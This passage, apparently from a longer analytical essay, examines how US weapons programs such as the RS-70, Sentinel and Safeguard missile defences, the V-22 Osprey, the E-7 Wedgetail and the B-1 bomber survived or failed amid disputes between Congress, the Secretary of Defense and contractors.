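Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, also objected to McNamara withholding money that Congress had appropriated. For fiscal year 1962 Congress had appropriated $400 million for the B-70, and McNamara had released only the $220 million he had asked for. In March 1962 Vinson's committee approved $491 million for the RS-70, against a request for $171 million, and "directed, ordered, mandated, and required" the Secretary of the Air Force to spend it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and makes the President their commander-in-chief, and the courts had not settled whether Congress could make a President buy a weapon.

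Just before the House was due to vote, Kennedy invited Vinson to talk in the White House Rose Garden. Vinson then agreed to replace the order with an authorisation, and McNamara promised a new study. McNamara told Beatovich in 1990 that there had been no bargain. As he remembered it, neither man changed his position, but both thought they shouldn't ask the Supreme Court to settle the dispute. By then, he was the only one of the three people present who was still alive, so nobody could check his account. Vinson got his study, although McNamara had already studied the aircraft more than once and reached the same answer each time.

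The Air Force's own under-secretary ran the new study. The Air Force thought it proved the RS-70 feasible and valuable, but McNamara still said no. Congress appropriated $362.6 million for fiscal year 1963, and McNamara released about $207 million of it, for experimental B-70s rather than the RS-70. Presidents now have less freedom to withhold appropriated money, because a 1974 law requires them to get Congress's consent first.

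The RS-70 program was over by mid-1963. North American finished two experimental aircraft at a total cost of just under $1.5 billion, and they first flew in September 1964 and July 1965. The objectors' judgement has held up fairly well. The B-52 is still flying, almost sixty years after Twining expected it to be obsolete. Soviet designers built an interceptor, the MiG-25, to counter the B-70, and went ahead with it even though the Americans had cancelled the bomber. The B-70's supporters had hoped it would force the Soviet Union to spend money on defenses, and some of that spending happened without the United States buying the fleet.

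The Air Force went back to designing bombers, this time to fly under Soviet radar, and that work eventually led to the B-1. Flying low answered the critics better than the RS-70 had, because it changed the feature of the aircraft they had objected to.

### Nike-Zeus and Sentinel

The Army's first system for shooting down long-range missiles was Nike-Zeus, which used a nuclear-armed interceptor. According to *Chapter 2. NIKE-X SYSTEM* of the Bell Laboratories project history, its designers meant it to protect cities and industry from a fairly light attack, and each tracking radar could follow only one target at a time. From 1960 the Army pressed to deploy it. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, was sceptical, and Eisenhower and Kennedy accepted its advice.

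McNamara started an improved version, Nike-X, in 1963. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) describes its two main advances. The new radars steered their beams electronically, so they could handle many targets quickly. It also had two kinds of interceptor: the long-range Spartan, to work above the atmosphere, and the very fast Sprint, to catch whatever got through. These changes dealt with faults in Nike-Zeus, but McNamara still wouldn't deploy the system. His analysts had found that civil defence and offensive missiles better able to penetrate Soviet defences would save more American lives per dollar. He also expected the Soviet Union to cancel out any American defence by building more missiles.

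In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of leaving an "ABM gap" (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile). China had also tested its first hydrogen bomb that June. McNamara announced the decision in a speech in September. Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) recounts that he argued a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, then endorsed a light one, Sentinel, against the few simple missiles that China might have in the following decade. TIME's *The ABM* repeated a joke that Sentinel's real target was American Republicans. McNamara admitted that the grounds for building it were "marginal".

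### The dispute over decoys

Sentinel's defenders had a plausible technical case. The Spartan interceptor didn't need to hit a warhead directly, because its nuclear explosion would send X-rays and neutrons across a large part of the sky. According to TIME's *How to Zap an ICBM*, defence planners believed that for about $4 billion a fairly small number of Spartan batteries could protect the whole country from a primitive attack.

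The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published the best-known reply in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that China could use fairly simple countermeasures to get past a light defence. Above the atmosphere there is almost no air, so a metal-coated balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons, along with clouds of thin metal strips called chaff, and the defender must either use radar to tell these decoys from the warhead or waste interceptors on them. Once everything falls into the atmosphere, drag slows the light objects more than the warhead, so the defender can tell them apart. Only Sprint could be launched that late, and it protected such a small area that the country would have needed huge numbers of Sprints to cover some 200 large urban areas.

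Sentinel's defenders replied that China had no long-range missile force yet and could hardly build good decoys for its first one. According to TIME, Bethe answered that Chinese engineers would design their missiles with the American defence in mind. Neither side could test its claim against real Chinese missiles. But the critics' argument rested on a weaker assumption, because it required only that China eventually learn some well-known tricks, while the defenders' argument required that China not learn them for many years.

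The choice of sites did more immediate political damage. Ten of the fifteen areas were major cities, and their residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby.

### Safeguard

Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel in February 1969, and Nixon announced its successor, Safeguard, in March. The first two of up to twelve sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. Safeguard also kept the aim of defending the population against a light Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

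Moving the defenses from cities to missile silos calmed the local protests, but it also made technical sense because silos are much easier to defend. The defenders can ignore any warhead heading for empty ground and wait for the atmosphere to strip away the decoys. They also need to save only enough silos to strike back.

But the equipment was still almost the same as Sentinel's. Each site depended on a single large radar that engineers had designed for a small Chinese attack. A Soviet attack could destroy that radar first and leave the site useless, or set off a high-altitude nuclear explosion that blocked the radar's view of part of the sky. The Army had wanted two radars at each site but didn't get them.

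A Defense Department review in late 1969 estimated that if 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads arrived, four completed Minuteman sites would allow 200 to 300 missiles to survive. About 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defence. The private estimates were worse. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that in one Army analysis the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, warned the administration that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its missions. The Army's pessimism warrants some skepticism because the Army wanted money for a new system designed specifically to defend silos, but Bell had no such obvious reason to understate the value of its own product.

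Safeguard's supporters didn't agree on what it was for. Kissinger warned Nixon that some of them wanted only to protect the missiles, while others saw a first step towards defending cities against the Soviet Union. Laurence Lynn, who worked for Kissinger, later noted that in the first year each advocate could claim whatever purpose was "most congenial to the speaker and his audience". That vagueness probably helped hold the coalition together.

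The new plan, Safeguard, still nearly lost in the Senate. In March 1969 one of Nixon's advisers expected senators to reject it by 58 votes to 42. All the former presidential science advisers opposed it, and outside scientists testified against it before several committees. Nixon lobbied senators personally. When John Glenn, the former astronaut, complained that nobody knew whether the system would work, Nixon asked whether Glenn had known that the first space shot would work. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved Safeguard. Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973.

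Safeguard became fully operational in North Dakota on 28 September 1975. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had already sharply limited missile defences on both sides. Congress voted almost immediately to close the site, and the Army took it out of service in February 1976. The system had cost over $30 billion in 2010 dollars, and the country did not deploy another defence against long-range missiles until after 2002.

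### When a new purpose is a sound one

A system's stated purpose can change for legitimate reasons. Threats change, and a government that has paid for a radar should consider other uses for it. Opponents also change their arguments. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that many opponents of missile defence had once been sceptical of nuclear deterrence but now defended it firmly, while Safeguard's supporters had begun to question it.

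When a weapon's stated purpose changes, it is more useful to ask what happened just before the switch than whether the purpose is new. The switch may be sound if the evidence about the enemy had changed, but it is probably an attempt to save the program if only the opposition to the weapon had grown. Newness is a poor test because sponsors can promote a minor purpose after the main one runs into trouble. They did this with the B-70, which already had reconnaissance on its list of uses in 1959, and with Sentinel, after McNamara had mentioned protecting Minuteman as a side benefit in 1967. A real change of job should also lead to changes in the equipment, and someone should compare the weapon with other ways of doing the new job before the government commits to it. Supporters should also be able to agree on one main purpose, because otherwise nobody can say what result would count as failure.

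The RS-70 does badly on most of these tests. According to the Air Force's official account, the objections prompted the change. The loss of the U-2 was new evidence about the enemy, but it counted against flying a large aircraft over the Soviet Union at high altitude, as the RS-70 would still have done. However, the proposed radar and missiles were real changes, and finding surviving targets was a real problem. McNamara compared the RS-70 with an alternative and judged the alternative better.

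It is less clear whether China was the real reason for Sentinel or a pretext. China had tested a nuclear bomb before the decision, and Pentagon advisers had been studying the problem for some time, as the section on China in a Defense Science Board report (1966) shows. A light defence also suited the limited threat China posed. But Johnson had strong electoral reasons to want some kind of missile defence, and no one found a lasting answer to the objection about decoys.

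Safeguard looks much more like a rescue. The new purpose made sense in itself, because the Soviet missile force was growing and silos were easier to defend. But the administration kept a radar that suited the old purpose, and its supporters disagreed about the main aim. The science committee and the Army both raised the objection about the single radar, and it was overridden, since it neither changed the design nor received an answer.

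The two cases also differ in who supplied the new purpose. The Air Force supplied it for the B-70, as an explanation based on a service's attachment to its weapons would predict. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* tests four explanations for the switch from Sentinel to Safeguard and concludes that each president's domestic political needs explain it best. The Army's conduct supports that conclusion. The Army wanted some kind of missile defence, but within a year of Nixon's announcement its own missile defence staff were telling officials that Safeguard would do little to protect Minuteman missiles.

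## Appealing to Congress over the Secretary of Defense

A new purpose saves a weapon only if someone who controls funding accepts that purpose. McNamara never accepted the RS-70. Carl Vinson tried in 1962 to require him by law to spend money on it, but backed down. Supporters of later weapons have also appealed to Congress over the Secretary of Defense, and some have had more success.

The appeal starts when the Secretary leaves a weapon out of the budget request, or asks for only enough money to close the programme. The chief of the service that wanted the weapon works for the Secretary and has to support the President's budget in public. But during confirmation, senior officers promise the Senate that they will give their personal views if a committee asks. A sympathetic legislator can therefore get the chief's own opinion by asking for it at a hearing.

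People outside the chain of command can lobby Congress without being asked. Retired generals write letters, associations collect their signatures, and contractors remind legislators which factories would lose work. The armed services and appropriations committees then put money for the weapon into their bills. If they expect the Department to close the programme anyway, they may also add a provision that forbids cancelling the contract.

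The Secretary can obey such a ban and still leave the weapon out of the next budget request, so its supporters may have to win every year. A single loss may be hard to reverse, because a closed production line is expensive to reopen. Congress also rejects some appeals. In 2009 the Senate sided with Secretary Robert Gates and voted against buying more F-22 fighters.

### Unfunded priorities lists

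Serving officers also have a formal way to tell Congress what the budget left out. Since the authorisation act for fiscal year 2017, the U.S. Code has required the service chiefs to send Congress a list of unfunded priorities within ten days of the President's budget. The heads of the combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must do the same. An item qualifies if the budget doesn't fund it and a war plan or another approved requirement makes it necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the services were, by some accounts, already routinely sending such lists by the mid-1990s, and an act for 2013 stated that officers "should" send them.

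GAO's September 2025 review, *Defense Budget*, counted more than 1,600 items worth $134 billion on the lists for fiscal years 2020 to 2025, equal to about 3 per cent of what Presidents had requested for the Department. The yearly total rose from $14.7 billion to $30 billion over that period, then to $53.7 billion for 2026. Procurement made up 41 per cent of the six-year total, including about $23 billion for aircraft.

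These totals partly measure how much officers choose to report. Indo-Pacific Command's list grew from $3.5 billion to $11 billion in one year because its new leaders included everything, while their predecessors had listed only the most important items. A commentary in Defense One (2025) argued that the long lists for 2026 proved the White House had asked for too little money. The lists may also show that officers ask for more when they think they'll get it.

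Nobody has a good figure for how much of these lists Congress funds. GAO examined 11 of the organisations that send lists and found that about half of the budget lines connected to their items received more than the President had requested. But one line can pay for several activities, so the extra money didn't necessarily go to the listed item. For 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more than $20 billion for listed items, but the final law left most of them without full funding. The committee's *Defense, 2027* bill, released in November 2026, offered $1.9 billion in flexible money for "emerging and unfunded requirements".

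Critics call these documents wish lists. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who introduced a bill to repeal several of the requirements, argued that the Department's priorities should be in its budget. Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a similar bill in the next Congress. Neither bill got out of committee, although Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, said in 2023 that he would support repeal. The critics' best example is a $1.7 billion destroyer that appeared on a list for 2022. Some legislators then asked whether the Navy had put what it most wanted in its official budget. The Marine Corps later used its list the same way to ask for an amphibious ship.

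Supporters of the lists answer that Congress needs military advice the Secretary hasn't filtered. If legislators hear only from him, they can't easily find out what risks he has accepted for the country. Legislators had some reason to worry in 2009, when Gates limited access to information about the cuts he was planning. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2021 that the lists gave lawmakers a "flexibility option".

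The lists are a poor way for Congress to get the advice it needs. A chief who adds an item doesn't have to give anything up to pay for it, and CAPE isn't required to submit a matching list of weapons it would cut. Congress tried to fix part of this by telling the Secretary to rank the items across all the lists. For 2024 and 2025 he replied that none of them mattered more than anything already in the budget. Officers must also explain why each item was left out of the budget, which would help legislators tell a weapon that analysts had rejected from one left out only for lack of money. When GAO checked the lists for 2025, five of the 11 organisations had omitted required information, including such explanations.

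The lists for 2027 were a good test of whether officers use them to disagree with the Secretary. The administration wanted $1.5 trillion for defence, and the Army, Navy and Air Force together asked for just over $3 billion more, all of it for construction, according to Defense Daily's *With $1.5 Trillion Request, Army, Air Force, Navy's Unfunded Lists Focus Solely*. The Marine Corps, the Space Force and several commands told Congress that they had no unfunded needs, Breaking Defense reported. Shorter lists make sense when the budget is that large, but this budget left out the E-7, and the Air Force listed only 41 construction projects, so the aircraft's supporters had to make their case elsewhere. The Air Force's leaders may have agreed with the Secretary about the E-7 or preferred not to contradict him in writing.

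### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to carry troops ashore from ships, replacing ageing CH-46 helicopters. Two Marine officers who favoured the aircraft wrote accounts of the dispute while studying at the National War College. One of these, *To Clip an Osprey's Wings* (Jensen, 1991), nevertheless reports that the Marines' head of aviation first rejected the idea as too risky. John Lehman, the civilian Secretary of the Navy, persuaded the Marines after seeing an experimental tiltrotor fly at the 1981 Paris Air Show. The Army planned to buy 231 Ospreys but stopped paying in 1985, apparently because the programme threatened its own $42 billion helicopter project.

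Dick Cheney became Secretary of Defense in March 1989 with instructions from President George H. W. Bush to cut spending. He cancelled the V-22 after 39 days in office, a month after its first flight. Cheney said the country couldn't afford it and that it mattered less than other needs. *The V-22 Controversy* (Tracy, 1992) reports that he looked for programmes that hadn't yet entered production, because stopping them avoided the largest bills.

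David Chu, who led the office that later became CAPE, had opposed the V-22 under three earlier Secretaries. His exact reasons are unclear. Some of Jensen's sources said Chu thought the technology too risky, others that he thought the aircraft more capable than the job required, and others that he had personal reasons. Chu's office twice cancelled an interview with Jensen. In 1984 Chu had written that the aircraft would have many uses if it lived up to its potential, and named 26 possible missions besides six main ones. That doesn't contradict his later opposition, since nobody knew in 1984 whether the aircraft would live up to its potential.

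The cancellation prompted the aircraft's loosely connected supporters to organise a campaign. Bell Helicopter and Boeing, its joint builders, contacted prominent former Marines, including business leaders. Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania congressman whose district would do some of the work, assembled supporters from Ron Dellums on the left to Bob Dornan on the right. Tracy puts the subcontractors in 47 states. Jensen, writing a year earlier, says that almost 40 states had a stake in production and that the programme would employ about 35,000 people. Neither explains where these numbers came from, and the state totals count a state with one small supplier the same as one with an assembly line. Statisticians have separately studied whether local jobs decide votes.

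The Marine Corps' commandant, General Alfred Gray, publicly supported the President's budget, which left out the V-22. But when committees asked for his own opinion, he told them that the V-22 was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46. Tracy thought the Marines' backing was essential because without it other legislators might have dismissed the aircraft as a favour to a few districts.

Congress and Cheney then repeated the same dispute for three years:

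| Fiscal year | What Congress did | What the Department did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Restored development money, but put off production until an independent study was complete | Withheld the money in November 1989 |
| 1991 | Restored development money and added some to prepare for production | Withheld it again |
| 1992 | Voted almost $800 million, nearly $200 million more than the contractors had said they needed | Refused to spend it until the summer of 1992 |
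| 1993 | Funded the programme in full | Had already given way |

Cheney withheld the money even though the 1974 law requires a President to get Congress's consent. He gave way only after GAO advised, in the spring of 1992, that the Department had no authority to withhold it. Tracy suggests that Cheney may have picked the fight to draw attention away from weapons he cared about more, but offers this as speculation and has no documents to support it.

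### What the experts said in 1990

Analysts outside the Secretary's office disagreed with Chu about the aircraft. The Institute for Defense Analyses compared the V-22 with its alternatives in a study Congress had requested, delivering five classified volumes in April 1990. According to Jensen, the study found that the V-22 was the most cost-effective and survivable choice in every mission it examined.

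Jensen was a partisan, and the public could not read the classified volumes. But the Institute worked for the Defense Department, and someone from Chu's office chaired the steering group that dealt with its analysts, so the analysts had little reason to overstate the aircraft's merits. Chu's office seems to have made up its mind in advance. In December 1989, four months before the study was finished, it wrote that the result would not affect Cheney's decision, because affordability and priority would probably prevail again.

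Chu told a Senate subcommittee in July 1990 that the V-22 was still unaffordable. He and the Institute could both have been right, since an aircraft can be cost-effective and still cost more than the Secretary has to spend. But the Marines needed something to replace the CH-46, so the V-22 was unaffordable only if the alternative was much cheaper. Weldon made this point at the time and added that any alternative would also be somebody's pork. In December 1991 the Department proposed to reopen the production line for the CH-46, a helicopter from the 1950s. The line had been idle for twenty years.

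In a Department memorandum from August 1990, officials planned to tell Congress that it was too early to produce the V-22, that the aircraft was "nice to have", that it ranked higher with constituents than with the military, and that not every programme works as well as its champions claim. The memorandum also noted that the Department had not openly opposed the aircraft on capability or reliability. On paper, then, officials mostly objected to its price and priority. The study countered the claim that helicopters were a better use of the money. Congress gave more weight to civil aviation, jobs, fear of Japanese and European competition, and other reasons than to the objection about affordability.

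### The V-22 in service

The doubts about the technology proved well founded. In July 1992 a prototype crashed into the Potomac River and killed all seven people on board. The Marines had expected to start using the aircraft in the early 1990s, but they were still testing it in 2000, when two crashes killed 23 of them. That November the test office judged the V-22 effective in its missions but unsuitable for service, because it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. Two months later the Marine Corps removed the commander of its Osprey training squadron over allegations that he had told his staff to falsify maintenance records. The services stopped flying the aircraft for about seventeen months while engineers made changes, and the Department approved full production in 2005.

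GAO reported in 2009 that the V-22, deployed to Iraq in 2007, had completed its missions there and that its speed and range gave commanders options that helicopters didn't. But on average only about 62 per cent of the aircraft were fit to fly a mission, against a required minimum of 82 per cent. The planned purchase had fallen from nearly 1,000 to fewer than 500, and the cost of each aircraft had risen by 148 per cent. Jensen had warned in 1991, when the plan was for 657 aircraft at about $42 million each, that a much higher price would force a smaller order, which would raise the price again.

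Between March 2022 and November 2023, four more V-22 crashes killed twenty American service members. Investigators traced one of them to a clutch fault that engineers had known about for years. In another, off Japan, a gearbox failed and the crew kept flying despite warnings. The services then grounded the fleet for about three months. In December 2025, GAO and the Navy command that manages the V-22 each published a safety review. The Navy's reviewers concluded that risks had been building up since the aircraft entered service, partly because the programme had been slow to correct known faults. They expected the work on gearboxes and clutches to last into the 2030s. GAO found that the programme had dozens of unresolved safety risks, some potentially catastrophic.

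None of this proves that Cheney was right to cancel the V-22, because helicopters also crash and nobody can say how many Marines would have died in the ones he wanted to buy. The Institute's analysts correctly argued that a tiltrotor could do things a helicopter couldn't. But the V-22's supporters were wrong about when it would be ready and what it would cost, and its safety has been worse than they led Congress to expect.

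### The E-7 Wedgetail

Retired officers led the public campaign for the E-7, whereas the V-22 had a serving commandant to speak for it. The Air Force had announced in 2022 that it would buy the aircraft, which Australia was already flying, and expected the first ones in service in 2027. By the time the Department moved to cancel the programme in June 2025, that date had slipped to 2032, according to 45eNord.ca's *Dans une tournure ironique des événements, la Maison Blanche veut attaquer le* (2026). TWZ's *Step Toward Blocking E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Program Cancellation Taken By Congress* reports that the Department gave the delays and the rising price as major reasons for its decision. The Department planned to rely on five extra E-2D Hawkeyes, the Navy's smaller radar aircraft, until satellites could take over.

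Sixteen retired four-star officers signed the letter asking Congress to save the E-7 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Poised to Save E-7 Wedgetail in New NDAA*). The Air Force had asked for just under $200 million for 2026, presumably to wind the programme down. The House Armed Services Committee added $600 million and the Senate committee added $700 million. The senators also wanted $108 million for an E-7 operations centre at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma (Mesch, 2025, *Senate authorizers seek $700M plus-up to E-7A Wedgetail program*). By 31 July, less than two months after the cancellation became public, all four defence committees had included money for the aircraft in their bills (Mesch, 2025, *DOD plans to cancel E-7A Wedgetail appear dead*).

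Senate appropriators engaged with the Department's case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate's $852 Billion Defense Budget Saves Wedgetail, Keeps Space Force Flat* reports that legislators doubted five Hawkeyes could meet the demand before the satellites were ready. The appropriators told the Air Force to report on how it would control the aircraft's cost and design requirements. They also noted that the Department had already put more than $2 billion into the programme, which alone is a weak reason to continue.

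The ban followed in December. The authorisation act stopped the Department from using its 2026 funds to end the prototype contract, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Advances NDAA Language to Block E-7 Wedgetail Cancellation* (2025), and it also covered the production line. Another clause required the Air Force to keep at least 16 of its old E-3 radar aircraft in service. TWZ's *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Program Cancellation Reversal Advances In Congress* explains that the Air Force could go below that number once it had bought enough E-7s, or if it gave Congress a plan for doing the E-3's work another way. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma had proposed an earlier version of the clause. The Air Force had not announced plans to retire E-3s that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Senate, House Start Crafting Conference 2026 NDAA*, so the clause's main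 effect was to give the service another reason to buy E-7s.

The authorisation act approved about $847 million for the E-7, and the appropriations agreement of January 2026 raised its funding above $1 billion, TWZ reported. The attempt to cancel the E-7 had already done some damage. In November 2025 seven NATO countries dropped a joint plan to buy the aircraft, and FlightGlobal says they cited Washington's apparent loss of confidence in it.

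Congress's victory covered only one year, and the first budget request for 2027 left the E-7 out again. In March 2026, the month Iran destroyed the E-3, the Air Force added five development aircraft to the two prototypes on contract. In May, Hegseth told House appropriators that he had sent the White House budget office an amendment to fund the E-7, according to *Pentagon confirms it will continue with the acquisition of E-7 Wedgetails* (Camargos Pereira, 2026).

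After Hegseth's reversal, the dispute shifted to who should pay. House appropriators included E-7 money in the bill they released on 10 June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The White House sent its formal request a week later, proposing to use the Hawkeye money and $899 million from a classified Air Force account. The House committee refused to take the Hawkeye money but agreed to take the $899 million.

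The Air Force has since acted as though the programme will continue. In August it asked companies about building training equipment for E-7 crews, according to Singsit's *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers* (2026). The money was still not final in mid-November because Congress had not passed a defence appropriations act for 2027, and temporary government funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

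### Whether the war proved the E-7's supporters right

The war bore out one of the supporters' arguments, since it exposed a gap that, as Military Times reports, satellites can't yet fill.

But the E-7 won't enter service until 2032, so it doesn't fill a gap in 2026 either. All seven E-7s on contract are development aircraft, and the Air Force has not yet decided to produce more. Hawkeyes could arrive sooner because Northrop Grumman is already building them for the Navy. The shortage that the war exposed therefore supports the stopgap that the Department proposed in 2025 at least as well as it supports the E-7, if five Hawkeyes would have been enough. The House committee now wants six Hawkeyes in 2027 as well as the E-7.

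The war didn't settle Hegseth's objection about the E-7's survival in combat, because the E-3 was on the ground when Iran destroyed it. An E-7 parked on the same airfield would have been just as exposed.

The E-7's price is also unsettled, and the plan that the House committee ordered from the Air Force is not due until the 2028 budget. Until then nobody can say whether the aircraft that supporters saved is worth the money. Senate appropriators have proposed an extra $2 billion for the aircraft-tracking satellites that were supposed to make the E-7 unnecessary. If Congress adopts both committees' proposals, it will pay for the E-7, more Hawkeyes and the satellites.

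## Contracts, jobs, campaign money and hiring

Legislators who save a weapon from cancellation usually give military reasons. Their critics suspect that factory jobs and campaign donations matter more. Contractors seek political support mainly by placing subcontracts in many districts, contributing to campaigns, lobbying, and hiring former officials. These practices are mostly legal and easy to document, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a decision.

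### Spreading the work

Spreading contracts over many districts gives legislators a reason to protect a programme. Spinney thought this political engineering complemented buy-in, because by the time the true cost emerges, too many voters depend on the work for Congress to stop it easily. The contractor and the legislator don't have to strike a bargain, since the contractor places the work early and the legislator later has jobs to defend. Spreading the work makes the weapon politically harder to cancel without making it any better.

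Spinney also thought that political engineering favoured complicated weapons over simple ones. A complicated weapon has more subsystems, so its builder has more subcontracts to hand out.

A long list of suppliers doesn't prove a political motive, because aircraft contain thousands of specialised parts made by firms already scattered across the country. In 2016 the Air Force named seven firms that would build parts of its new B-21 bomber, while keeping much of the programme secret. POGO, an advocacy group that criticises military waste, took this as a sign that the programme's planners were spreading the work to win votes. They may have been, but the bomber needed engines and electronics from specialised firms in any case. The evidence would be clearer if a contractor had passed over a cheaper or better supplier because of where it was located.

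### The B-1 bomber

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to fly deep into the Soviet Union at treetop height and close to the speed of sound. Rockwell International was the main builder, and 5,200 companies in 48 states eventually received contracts for the project, according to the journalist Nick Kotz in *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*.

The main technical objection to the B-1 was that a bomber no longer needed to enter Soviet airspace. Older aircraft could stay outside it and fire cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that carry a warhead. In 1976 Alton Quanbeck and Archie Wood of the Brookings Institution concluded that such a force would cost less than an equally effective force of B-1s, and recommended against producing the B-1.

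By then the Air Force and Rockwell were lobbying together. Kotz describes meetings at the Pentagon in 1975 where officers and company officials decided who should approach each member of Congress and kept coded tally sheets of past and expected votes. To reach Howard Baker, a senator from Tennessee, they relied on a retired Air Force colonel who worked for Avco, which stood to earn up to $1 billion building the bomber's wings in Nashville. Kotz argues that the officers were breaking a federal law against lobbying by executive-branch officials. In August 1976 Rockwell asked its shareholders and employees to write to Congress, and later thanked its workers for more than 80,000 letters.

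It is hard to tell how many votes this campaign won, because the B-1 already had a large majority before the lobbying started. In 1974 the House voted 309 to 94 against an amendment to kill the bomber, and a Senate proposal to halve its development money got only 31 votes. The lobbyists may mostly have been keeping support they already had.

The B-1's supporters failed to win over President Jimmy Carter, who had called the bomber wasteful during his campaign and cancelled production on 30 June 1977. *A Tale of Two Bombers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he thought recent progress in cruise missiles had made the B-1 unnecessary. *Carter's Big Decision*, in Time, put the price of a B-1 at more than $100 million and that of a cruise missile at less than $1 million.

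Since one bomber can carry many missiles, comparing whole forces is fairer. The Air Force later planned to deploy about 3,000 cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Bomber Options for Replacing B-52s* (Mitchell, 1981). At Time's prices, they would have cost less than $3 billion, while the 244 B-1s the Air Force wanted would have cost over $24 billion. The gap is still large, although these figures leave out the cost of adapting and running the B-52s that would carry the missiles.

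To keep the production line open, Rockwell made an unsolicited offer in October 1977 to build two more aircraft for no more than $680 million, and gave the government until 1 November to accept. GAO reported that the company thought it would need about 90 days to bring its subcontractors back. The following February the House voted to take back the money for the extra aircraft, and the President's decision stood despite Rockwell's large supplier network.

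Research continued as Rockwell finished a fourth test aircraft and the Air Force kept flying the prototypes, mainly to improve the equipment for jamming enemy radar. The Los Angeles Times article *A Send-Off for Last B-1 Bomber* says Congress insisted on these flights. By 1981 the first B-1 had almost 1,900 hours of flight testing.

### The revival of 1981

Those test flights became valuable in 1980, when Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a new bomber and have the first ones in service by 1987. The candidates included the B-1, a stretched version of the smaller FB-111, and a stealth bomber, designed to be very hard to detect on radar. Only the first two had a realistic chance of meeting the deadline. Mitchell explains, however, that the Senate had favoured the FB-111 and that the compromise wording hurt the immediate prospects of Rockwell's B-1.

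On 2 October 1981, President Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, which President Jimmy Carter had cancelled in 1977. He ordered 100 of a modified version, the B-1B, and kept the stealth bomber for the 1990s. Changes in politics since 1977 probably helped the B-1 more than its suppliers did. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, Iran had taken American hostages, and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the B-1's cancellation had come to symbolise Carter's weakness. Mitchell thought the B-1 had been helped, both economically and politically, by the $5 billion to $6 billion the government had already spent on developing it and by firms' desire to win back the work they had lost in 1977. But the firms had wanted that work just as much when the bomber was cancelled.

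The supplier network had not fully survived the cancellation. After 1982, production required 27,000 workers and several new plants. Most of those jobs resulted from the revival, so they can't have caused it, though firms and unions could lobby for jobs they hoped to get.

William Perry, who had been Carter's research chief at the Defense Department, raised a second objection, that spending billions on the B-1 would leave too little money for the stealth bomber. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, at one point agreed with critics that by 1990 the B-1 would be unable to get through Soviet defences, then retracted the statement. The Air Force replied that keeping the older bombers capable of getting through would cost $20 billion to $28 billion, about as much as buying B-1s. But advocates of cruise missiles denied that so many bombers needed to get through. A better argument for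 the B-1 was that the Soviet Union would have to defend itself against bombers and missiles at the same time. Because this argument addressed the merits, the objection to the B-1 was outweighed more than it was overridden.

Rockwell delivered all 100 B-1Bs by April 1988, but they did not work as well as Congress had been led to expect. Testifying for GAO, Conahan (1987) said in *The B-1B Aircraft Program* that their performance fell well short of what was originally intended. The radar that guided the bomber over hills reacted to ground that wasn't there. In one week in January 1987, 21 of the 24 aircraft at a Texas base had fuel leaks.

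The most serious fault was in the defensive electronics, which were supposed to detect and jam Soviet radar. They could not meet their specification without a major redesign, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989). Engineers had worked on the system since 1974, continuing after Carter cancelled the first B-1, and the Department had cited its experience with that bomber as a reason to expect few technical problems. An upgrade the Air Force later proposed would have made the B-1B only slightly more likely to survive, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1992).

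The sceptics were less accurate about cost. In 1981 the Congressional Budget Office projected a total cost of almost $40 billion, including inflation. By early 1989 the Air Force had incurred about $31 billion, although repairs and improvements were still to come. As for Perry's warning, the Air Force eventually bought 21 stealth bombers instead of the 132 it had hoped for, but the end of the Cold War was a major reason for that.

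The B-1 lost its nuclear role in the 1990s and became a conventional bomber. By the Air Force's count, eight B-1s dropped nearly 40 per cent of the coalition's bomb tonnage in the first six months of the war in Afghanistan, where B-52s were also bombing. The Taliban had almost no air defences, so the B-1s' record there is poor evidence of how they would have fared over the Soviet Union.

### Whether local jobs decide votes

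*A Crash Before Takeoff* (Summers, 1988) quotes Kotz's description of the military-industrial complex as "a community of interests, backgrounds, professions and ideologies". Kotz didn't regard the B-1's supporters as conspirators. If he is right, influence is very hard to measure. A legislator who votes for a bomber with parts made in her district may be protecting jobs, or she may have wanted a strong defence long before she ran for office.

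Legislators like her also tend to seek seats on the defence committees. An essay in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, points out that the members of those committees come largely from places with military bases or defence firms. Contractors then donate to them because they sit on the committees. Jobs, donations and votes would therefore be correlated even if none of them caused the others.

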